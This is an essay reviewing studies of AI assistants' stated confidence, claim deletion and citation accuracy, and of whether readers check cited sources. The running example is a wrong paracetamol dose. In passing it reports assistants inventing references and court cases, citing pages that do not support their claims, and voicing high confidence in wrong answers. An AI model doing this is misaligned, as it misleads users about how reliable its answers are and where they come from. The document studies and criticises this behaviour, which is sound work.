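*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares the confidence that models state, from 0 to 100, with how often they are right. The match varies a lot between recent models. On one version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 98.5. A user who believed those figures would expect about two errors, but there were 21. On a version with buried evidence, five of its answers had a confidence between 60 and 89, and only one of them was right. Its rare expressions of doubt were therefore useful warnings, but another 22 wrong answers on that version had a confidence of 90 or more. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the first version and mildly overconfident on the second.

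In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private set of multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst. Even Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident, so a label based on its confidence figures would make users a little too wary. Newer models were not always better calibrated, so a provider can't assume that its next release will fix the problem.

A model can also rank its answers usefully even if its probability estimates are inaccurate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and give a probability for each. The estimates had an AUC of 0.714, about the same as the labels in the invented example and well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. However, results from research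 mathematics may not carry over to questions about medicines.

According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. The researchers read the internal signal and steered the stated confidence to match, which greatly reduced the calibration error in every model they evaluated. A provider can examine its own model's internal activity, so it may have a usable signal even when the model sounds equally sure of everything. If it doesn't tell users, it is closer to the historian who knows that her tenth chapter is weak and doesn't mention it.

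### What readers pick up

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this internal signal reaches users. They used the probability a model assigned to its answer as its confidence. They showed people the question and the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

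The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing, and they tended to overestimate the models on the multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In further experiments, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people's ratings closely followed the wording. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that people were considerably better at judging those answers. However, this was a simulation based on existing responses, and nobody used an assistant that adjusted its wording in this way.

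People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, even in the matched cases. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to do better than the model, so knowing that its answer was doubtful didn't help them much. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

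In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. (This is not the Kim who wrote about prefaces.) Most participants also saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of these answers were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, worded in the first person for one group and impersonally for the other.

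| Group | Same answer as the assistant | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Assistant, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Assistant, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be chance.

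Accuracy probably rose because the doubts led people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants said they had done their own internet search for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the rest. The researchers placed the doubts at random, so an answer that began "I'm not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than any other. A search could still help, because it can confirm a right answer or expose a wrong one.

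Much of the overreliance remained. When the assistant was wrong and said in the first person that it wasn't sure, participants got only 52% of the questions right. People without the assistant got 65% right on the questions it answered wrongly. This breakdown was exploratory. The assistant was also wrong half the time, which makes any warning look more effective than it would with a more accurate assistant, because users have more to gain from doubting the answers.

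The wording also affected what people thought caused the doubt. Of those who saw impersonal doubt, 51.5% attributed it to conflicting evidence or a hard question, compared with 41.3% of those who saw first-person doubt. Only 7.4% attributed it to the assistant's own limitations, compared with 20.7%. In the paracetamol case, "It's unclear whether you can take 2,000 mg at once" would itself mislead, because the limit is printed on the packet and only the assistant is uncertain. One participant thought the assistant expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong".

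### Red and green numbers

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested colour highlighting with 120 participants, who used a search tool built on GPT-3 to find which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. For some participants, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Others saw both the red highlights and green ones on the more probable measurements. The rest saw plain text.

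All three groups did well on the first two comparisons, which were easy. In the third, the tool's first reply usually contained a wrong measurement. The right car was chosen by 26% of people who saw plain text, 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours. Most people who saw highlights asked the tool again, while most of those who saw plain text decided after one query.

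This is one of the largest benefits in the research on labels, but the researchers made the task unusually favourable by giving the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third task. A red number was therefore a good sign of an error, and asking again was a good way to correct it. Asking again would help much less with a model that repeats its errors. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested similar highlighting on logic questions without this help. It reduced overreliance but apparently also made people reject more good advice.

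Even under these conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw highlights chose the wrong car.

### What does "confidence" mean?

The largest study of such labels, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), combined interviews, a survey and an experiment. Four of its six authors worked at Meta, which makes its own assistant, when they did the research.

They began by interviewing eight regular users of AI, aged 16 to 29. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so "I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during their interview.

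These readings could lead users to act differently. Suppose an assistant prints "85%" under its answer about paracetamol. A user who takes this as a 15% chance of error might well check the packet. Someone who thinks that 85% of the answer is accurate may assume that the dose is in the accurate part, and someone who thinks the assistant has already checked the answer has no reason to look at the packet. Even a perfectly calibrated figure could therefore mislead two of the three. A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is, but a provider can easily prevent the confusion by writing "about 15 in 100 answers like this are wrong".

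Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday questions. Yet the least common ways of checking an answer were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots. People more often searched online or reviewed the sources. About 81% had noticed an inaccurate answer in the past month, and only 10% thought chatbots gave them "very much" of the information they needed to judge an answer.

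In the experiment, each of 5,151 US adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or badly wrong. The wrong labetalol answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some people saw no indicator. Others saw a high or low confidence label, the same label in a prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or the icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

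People rated the wrong answers almost as accurate as the right ones, at 3.63 compared with 3.78 on a five-point scale. The type of confidence indicator made very little difference, and ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator. The level of confidence it expressed mattered slightly more, with answers marked as high confidence averaging 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Marking an answer as high rather than low confidence therefore raised its rating about as much as being right did, even though the researchers had assigned the indicators regardless of whether the answers were right.

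When Warren and colleagues then told people whether the answer was right, the differences between types of indicator disappeared. This result is weaker evidence against the labels than it seems, because users like the man with the tablets have to decide before they know whether the answer is right.

The experiment also measured only what people thought of a screenshot. They had no decision to make and nothing at stake, so they had little reason to act on a label or think about it for long. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Spatharioti and colleagues, people could respond to a doubt by searching again, and many did. A label that barely changes a rating might still lead someone to check the packet.

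After learning the truth, people lost somewhat more trust in the chatbot if its answer had carried a high confidence indicator. Warren and colleagues suggest that providers may do better with conservative indicators. These would protect a provider's reputation, but a confidence figure that is deliberately too low is also false.

### Deleting the doubtful claims

Instead of labelling doubtful claims, a system can remove them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this in a way that keeps the error rate below a level chosen in advance. It works as follows:

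1. The model answers a question, and a further prompt splits the answer into separate claims.
2. The system gives each claim a reliability score. One method is to generate five more answers to the same question and count how many contain the claim.
3. People check every claim in a set of sample answers. For each answer, the researchers find the lowest cut-off at which only true claims remain, there and at every higher cut-off.
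4. They put these cut-offs in order and choose one that is high enough for most of the sample. With 50 sample answers and a permitted error rate of 20%, they take the 41st from the bottom.
5. When a user asks a new question, the system deletes every claim that scores below this cut-off and joins the rest into a shorter answer.

The new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, which is unknown. If the new question is drawn in the same way as the sample questions, this cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of 51 places in the ordered list. The chosen cut-off is high enough in 41 of those places, so the chance that every remaining claim is true is at least 41 in 51, or just over 80%.

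When Mohri and Hashimoto applied this to short biographies by GPT-4, the share of answers without a false claim rose from less than a third to about 80%, and about half of the claims remained. For questions people typed into Google, the share rose from 78% to 93%.

The guarantee is an average over questions. Suppose that 90 of every 100 questions are about geography and ten are about medicines, and that 85% of the geography answers and 35% of the medicine answers are entirely true. The overall figure is 80%, so the system meets its target even though most of its answers about medicines contain an error. The guarantee also no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions from those in the sample. It is an average over possible samples too, so a provider with an unrepresentative sample can miss its target. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their small samples at random,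 the results typically varied by about nine points.

The method is useful only if false claims tend to score lower than true ones. If all five extra answers from GPT-4o-mini support the 2,000 mg dose, that claim gets the highest possible score. The system could then remove it only by setting the cut-off so high that it deleted every other claim too. The resulting empty answer would count as a success because it contains no false claims.

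Deleting claims can also mislead. Suppose an answer gives the daily maximum of 4,000 mg and, less confidently, the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. If the system deletes the single-dose limit, the rest is true, but a man who reads it might still take four tablets at once. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains that Mohri and Hashimoto assume an answer is factual if each of its claims is, and it adds a requirement that the remaining claims also be coherent. To avoid misleading by omission, a system that deletes claims should at least show where it has done so.

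### What a label adds, and when it is too much

A good uncertainty label comes closer than a standing notice to giving users a fair chance to understand the risk. If the man with the tablets had seen "low confidence" under this answer and not under the last fifty, he would have had a reason to check the packet, but he still wouldn't have known what to look for. Highlighting "2,000 mg at once" would have helped, though less than a caveat about the single-dose limit.

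But a label might well have made things worse for him. In the dosing test by Kousar and colleagues, the models' confidence ratings were a weak signal of accuracy, so the label could easily have been "high confidence". The provider would then have endorsed the wrong dose in both the answer and the label. A provider that adds such labels without testing them takes on more responsibility than one that adds none.

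If a provider has good reason to think that an answer about a dose is only 30% likely to be right, there seems to be little reason to show it. OpenAI's rules for its models rank giving no answer above giving a wrong answer with a hedge.

Marking too many answers as doubtful also makes the labels less useful. Suppose an assistant gets 5 answers out of 100 wrong. If it marks 10 answers as doubtful and catches 4 of the errors, a marked answer has a 40% chance of being wrong and is worth checking. If it marks 50 answers to catch all 5 errors, that chance falls to 10%, and a user who checks every marked answer makes 45 unnecessary checks. Most people would soon stop checking, and the label would then work no better than a general disclaimer.

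Kim and colleagues found signs of these drawbacks. When the assistant was right but expressed impersonal doubt, participants got 83% of the questions right, compared with 95% when it expressed none. People who saw first-person doubt were also less willing to use the assistant, at 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 for people who saw no doubt. That gives providers a commercial reason to hedge too little. Confident errors can drive users away too, but only if somebody notices them.

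## Do the cited sources exist and support the answer?

An assistant can point the reader to a page that settles the question without knowing how likely its own answer is to be right, so citations avoid most of the problems with confidence labels. But the page has to exist and support the answer, and in the main audits so far, a large share of citations failed at least one of these requirements.

### How an assistant comes to cite

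A model can write a reference from memory. Its training text contained many references, so it can combine plausible authors, a real journal and a likely year into a citation for an article that doesn't exist. The court cases that ChatGPT invented and a lawyer filed as real were fakes of this kind. The link between a finding and the article that reports it is an arbitrary fact, like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues discuss. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* reports that researchers could confirm the existence of only 60 of 162 references from a chat tool built on GPT-4.

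Assistants with web search usually retrieve pages before they write, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches for the question, then passes passages from the pages it finds to the model, which writes an answer and links its sentences to those passages. Invented links are much rarer with this method because the addresses come from the search, not the model. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes a test of five models in which four gave many invalid addresses and the fifth, which searched first, did not have this problem.

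Retrieval can still go wrong. The search may return a poor page, or the model may misread a good one, or fill a gap from memory and attach the nearest link. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to make a model rely only on retrieved pages. Models can also rely on those pages too much. The paper cites ClashEval, an experiment in which models dropped correct knowledge in favour of a wrong page more than 60% of the time.

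Alternatively, the system writes the answer first and then searches for pages that match it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) mentions a version that also edits the answer to fit the pages it finds. Without that editing, the system can cite a page that shares the answer's wording but contradicts it. For example, a search for pages supporting "You can take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once" might well find the manufacturer's label, which mentions paracetamol, milligrams and single doses but gives a different limit.

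### Four tests for a citation

Suppose an assistant writes, correctly, that an adult should take no more than 1,000 mg of paracetamol at once. Its citation could still fail in four ways.

| What the assistant cites | Does the source exist? | Is it trustworthy? | Does it support the sentence? | Did the assistant use it to write the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leaflet that the model made up | No | – | – | – |
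| An anonymous forum post that gives the limit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The manufacturer's advice on storing the tablets | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The label, added after the model wrote from memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Whether a source is good enough depends partly on who is asking. One question in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, is whether a source is adequate for the user's context and intended action. A drug label for adults is trustworthy, but it is inadequate for a parent who wants to know a child's dose.

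A reader who only wants to confirm the 1,000 mg limit doesn't need to know whether the assistant used the label. But it matters if she treats the cited label as evidence of how the assistant works. If the model wrote the limit from memory, the match with the label was partly luck and gives her less reason to trust the next sentence. Outsiders can seldom find out, because they see the answer and the links but not how the model produced the answer. The audits therefore focus on whether sources exist and support the text.

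### Precision and recall

Liu and colleagues defined two measures that make such audits possible. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Suppose an answer makes four statements about the world. The first two each have one citation that fully supports them, the third has one that doesn't support it, and the fourth has none. Recall is two out of four, or 50%, and precision is two out of three, or 67%.

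Either measure is misleading alone. An assistant that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. One that wrote 20 sentences and cited a source, correctly, for only one of them would have perfect precision and 5% recall.

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and paid people to compare the answers with the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. Those versions are no longer in use, so the figures are now useful mainly as a starting point.

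Their finding that the engines with the most precise citations were rated the least helpful may have aged better, though the correlation of −0.96 comes from only four engines. Liu and colleagues think this is because an engine can get precise citations by copying from its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution. Its citations were accurate, but the statements they supported didn't answer the question. A provider can't measure the quality of an answer by its citations alone, and it has a commercial reason not to maximise their precision.

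### Do the links lead anywhere?

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search found each original in its first three results. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools were wrong on more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Grok 3 gave a citation that led to an error page in 154 of its 200 replies. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies.

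Few people ask an assistant where a paragraph came from, and the Tow Center concedes that its test may not reflect typical use. The test also didn't measure whether the citations in an ordinary answer support that answer. It does show that a tool can make up URLs even when it has web search, contrary to what the medical test at Stanford might suggest.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked the chatbot's references to research papers on orthopaedic surgery against PubMed, a medical research database, and found 49.34% of them entirely correct. The study calls this an upper bound on reliability, because a reference can be correct in every detail and still not support the claim. The test was a little too strict in one respect, because it counted small typing errors as failures, and a reader could probably still find a paper despite a wrong page number.

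### Do the sources support the sentences?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked support on a much larger scale in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their system, SourceCheckup, splits an answer into statements and compares each with the sources given for it. They ran it on seven models and 800 common medical questions, producing about 58,000 statement-source pairs, and doctors independently verified the results. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the answers, and sometimes contradicted them. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support.

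Nearly half of GPT-4o's answers contained at least one unsupported statement. That is bad, but it would be worse if the unsupported statements were spread at random. With 70% of statements supported, only about a third of three-statement answers would then be fully supported (0.7 cubed is 34%). So unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers.

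*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, describes the largest test of news answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists graded 2,709 answers. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, more than any other kind of problem, including inaccuracy.

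Much of that 31% is due to Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini the total would have been about 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it credited a source in words, such as "according to CBC News", that its links didn't support. The broadcasters may have prompted this by beginning each question with a request to use their own material where possible. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini complied only by crediting them in words. Ordinary users rarely make such a request, so 72% is probably too high for everyday use.

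The graders also had an interest in the result, because broadcasters compete with assistants for readers and CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI. But many of the examples are easy for anyone to judge. Many of the figures in ChatGPT's answer to a question about China's exports appeared in neither of its two sources. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the Gulf of Mexico, including a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak, but used only three. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references like these.

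Some sources existed but were unsuitable. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports, and Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla on a satirical column without saying it was satire. An audit that measured only precision could pass the column, since it may well contain the claim the assistant took from it.

### Longer research, better citations?

"Deep research" modes search in many steps and write long reports with many links, so one might expect them to cite better. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested five of them and four ordinary AI search tools on 303 questions. Of these, 168 were about matters of public debate and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A language model judged whether each source supported each statement.

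| System | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The two GPT-5 rows show that ChatGPT cited sources far better in its research reports than in its quick answers. A user who has learned to trust the links in the reports would be mistaken to trust those in the quick answers as much. Even so, roughly 40 of the 200 or so citations in an average report were wrong, based on the reports' error rate and an average of about 142 statements with 1.4 citations each.

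The exact figures call for some caution. The judging model's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.62). The researchers left out pages they couldn't open, about 15% of the total, so dead links didn't lower any system's score. They also give Gemini's precision as 40.3% in their text but 50.3% in their results table. Perplexity's results are hard to reconcile too. More than half of its citations reportedly supported their statements, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support, which is hard to explain unless nearly all of the good citations accompanied irrelevant statements.

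### How old are the figures?

All of these audits tested models that the companies have since replaced, though this can be unclear from the publication dates. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports on an April 2026 study in which no chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references, but the researchers had questioned the chatbots in February 2025.

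A possibly newer figure comes from Zakon.kz's *ИИ-чатботы ошибаются и выдумывают источники*, a Kazakh news item relaying a Fox News story about a study of the paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on contested political questions. The researchers judged that only 46% of 419 links were valid and supported the claim, and 104 led to pages that didn't exist. The item doesn't identify the model versions, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

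Citations have probably improved. When the BBC repeated its earlier test, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind had fallen from 51% to 37%. It would be unfair to assume that a quarter of an assistant's links are bad today because they were in 2023. But better models don't remove the cause, since a system can still retrieve the right page and write something the page doesn't support. In a recent case, OpenEvidence, a tool built around its citations, answered a question about managing miscarriage by summarising research that didn't apply.

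### A citation is a further claim

To decide whether a citation supported a statement, Liu and colleagues had people consider the statement with "According to the cited webpages" in front of it. This is a good account of what a citation means, because an assistant that puts a link after a sentence is also claiming that the source supports the sentence. Either claim can be true without the other. If the assistant cites a page about storing tablets for the 1,000 mg limit, the limit is still correct, but the claim that the page supports it is false.

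The man with the four tablets was therefore told two falsehoods, one about the dose and one about the label. A wrong citation, like a miscalibrated statement of confidence, gives the reader a new false belief, here that a reliable source has made the claim. That makes it a separate breach of the duty not to mislead.

A provider that places a link directly after a sentence presents the linked page as support for that sentence. OpenAI itself asks users to check whether the linked pages support the answer, which would be a strange request if they weren't meant to. A provider might reply that its links are only suggestions for further reading, which would be a fair description if they appeared in a separate list headed "search results".

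The better objection is that the link could have protected him, since the page it opened gave the right limit. If so, citing a good source can work as a precaution even when the source doesn't support the answer.

Citing a medicine's label can protect a user from a wrong answer about the dose, but only if he doubts that the label supports the answer. If he believes it does, he has little reason to open it, so the citation discourages the check that would protect him. The provider can take credit only for pointing him to the label, because it also told him wrongly that the label agreed with the answer. It could have offered the same help without the false claim by printing the link with the words "check the single-dose limit here".

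Invented sources can mislead users who follow a disclaimer's advice to check the answer. A reader who finds a dead link may become suspicious, but may equally assume that the page has moved. NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, worried that invented links to its site would make readers think it had quietly deleted stories. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work on patient information, warns that made-up references mislead patients who try to verify what they have read.

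### What an accurate citation adds

An accurate citation doesn't guarantee a true answer, because the source may be mistaken. Liu and colleagues accordingly separate verifiability from factuality. What the reader gains is a way to find the mistake, and a person or organisation to hold to it. The manufacturer stands behind its label, whereas Google has declined to stand behind Gemini's answers, so a good citation supplies some of the assurance that the assistant can't. (How much difference this makes depends on whether readers open the link.)

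For that reason, a provider shouldn't respond to false citations by removing all citations. An answer without links makes no false claims about sources, but the user has to search for them from scratch. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of what nine chatbots cited on surgical questions, four gave no references until the researchers asked for them, and then all nine did. Leaving them out was apparently more a choice of default than a limit of the systems.

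Providers can also check a citation more easily than a fact. A system may need to search widely and weigh conflicting sources to find out whether a statement is true, but to find out whether a page supports it, the system needs only the statement and the page, which it already has. SourceCheckup and DeepTRACE automated this comparison for tens of thousands of pairs of statements and sources. The judging models make mistakes, and running one on every answer would take time and money, but a provider could begin with answers about medicines. Comparing "you can take 2,000 mg at once" with the label would have had a good chance of exposing both the wrong dose and the wrong citation before the man saw them.

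## Do readers check the sources, and what do citations do to their trust?

The link beside the paracetamol answer could have prevented the man's double dose only if he had opened it. Most readers usually don't open such links. Experiments also suggest that a link can make people trust an answer more even if they never open it.

### Links chosen at random

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers trimmed them to three sentences. One group saw no citations. The others saw one or five, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address when the reader hovered over them. Some of these people got the top Google results for the answer, and the rest got addresses taken from other participants' questions,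 so an answer about the moon might have cited a page about mortgages.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Ding and colleagues estimate that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. The gain from random citations was 0.27 points smaller, at about 0.13.

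The paper concludes that citations raise trust even when they are random. The evidence that relevant citations raise trust is reasonable, but the evidence for random ones is much weaker. Their gain of 0.13 could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if ten different people had given them, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

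### Does checking cause distrust?

Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). Checking meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address, not reading the page. Those who checked trusted the answer less. When they checked random citations, their trust averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations (p = 0.38).

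The researchers didn't decide who would check, so the link between checking and distrust is only a correlation. Seeing that a cited address was irrelevant may have lowered trust. Equally, people may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or a vague answer may have caused both the doubt and the checking. Ding and colleagues expected the doubt to come first, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them.

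The comparison with uncited answers has the same problem. One group chose to check, while the other includes everyone who saw no citations, and the checkers might have rated the same answers even lower without a link. The comparison also doesn't rule out an effect, since the published figures imply that checked random citations could have lowered trust by about 0.6 points or raised it by about 0.2. To find out how checking affects trust, researchers would have to choose at random who opens the sources.

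### Invented links

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read real text from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, from gun control to vaccine schedules. Some saw it labelled as AI-generated and others as ordinary search results. On average, the AI label lowered trust in the same text.

In Li and Aral's study, adding reference links to the AI version raised trust and made people more willing to share the text. Whether the links were accurate, broken or invented made no detectable difference to the increase. Random links did lower trust in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, perhaps because readers can see at a glance that a link about mortgages looks wrong, but may have to open an invented link to discover the problem.

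Links clearly raised trust on three of the nine topics (jobs and AI, oversight of the police, and inflation) but not on vaccines or healthcare, the topics closest to a question about a dose. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree and among those who had never worked in technology.

Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed how certain the model was. The highlighting lowered trust, even when it marked high-confidence passages as well as low-confidence ones. A provider that cared only about being trusted would therefore do better to include invented links than to show uncertainty honestly.

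People who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the results. People who trusted the AI more also clicked more, but spent less time on what they read. Ding and colleagues found the opposite, which is a good reason not to treat a click as a sign of suspicion. Some people click because they doubt an answer, and others because they like it and want more.

### What sources do to decisions

A trust rating doesn't show whether someone would act on an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people adopted the assistant's answer as their own. (Kim and Liao, who tested "I'm not sure", also worked on this experiment.) Each of 308 US adults answered eight hard two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The assistant was wrong half the time. Its answer came alone,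 with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when the assistant was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

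Explanations made people agree more with the assistant whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. But real assistants nearly always explain their answers, so it is more realistic to compare an explanation alone with an explanation that has sources. In that comparison, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%.

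Participants opened at least one source in 318 of the 1,232 cases where they had the option, or 26%. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any. When the assistant was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't and 19.5% when there were no links. Participants also took about twice as long when they opened a source, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1.

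The researchers assigned the links at random, so offering them caused the fall in overreliance. But participants chose whether to click, and more careful people may have clicked more. More worryingly, when people opened a source to check a wrong answer from the AI, 63% of their own answers were still wrong, although all the sources were real and relevant. Finding the error could take work even after opening the page. For the Brazil question, a reader had to find two population figures and divide one by the other.

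Sources also made people more confident. When the assistant gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants' average confidence in their final answer was 5.43 out of 7 with links and 4.92 without. In their comments afterwards, 45 people wrote that they had overruled the assistant when what the linked sources contained contradicted it, while 29 wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no links.

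### How often people click in ordinary use

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzes the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app record it. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in 1% of visits to those pages, and on an ordinary result in 8%. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview.

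The 1% is probably a little low. Pew Research Center counted only the first three cited links and only the next page a person visited. It also collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, when some summaries may have cited different pages from the ones people originally saw. The figure also doesn't show how many people would ignore a source about a dangerous dose. Many searches need no source, and people usually didn't click on a result even when there was no summary.

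Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same browsing data more closely in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. Even after controlling for the wording of the search and each person's habits, they found that people who saw a summary were less likely to click on a result. They do not claim that the summaries caused the difference, because Google decides which searches get one.

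Newer figures are scarce. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 9% of people across 27 markets use chatbots for news and 4% say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, so nearly half of the users say they click through regularly. The Decoder reported the 4% under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources", but that figure includes people who don't use chatbots for news. The users may be exaggerating, and they are more interested in news than most people. Among those who do click, 44% say they want to verify facts.

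In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) observed 12 students as they judged the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but they held the mouse over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Twelve students are far too few for a reliable rate, but being told to judge accuracy should have made them check more than usual. They were mostly satisfied with the answers despite checking so few references.

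### Evidence or a badge

These findings fit together if a citation can work in two ways. It is evidence for a reader who opens it, because she can see whether the page supports the claim. Otherwise it works only as a sign of authority, since the reader knows that the assistant has attached a page to the claim but has to guess whether the page supports it. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), about 2.7% of the claims conflicted with a source that the summary cited, and nobody who read only the summary could have noticed.

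Trusting a citation without checking it can be reasonable. Historians rely on many footnotes they never look up, because an author who invented them would risk being exposed by a reader who did. This protection is much weaker when an assistant writes an answer for one person, since the only reader who could catch a false citation is the one relying on it. The assistant's provider could audit citations in place of other readers, but users rarely know whether it has.

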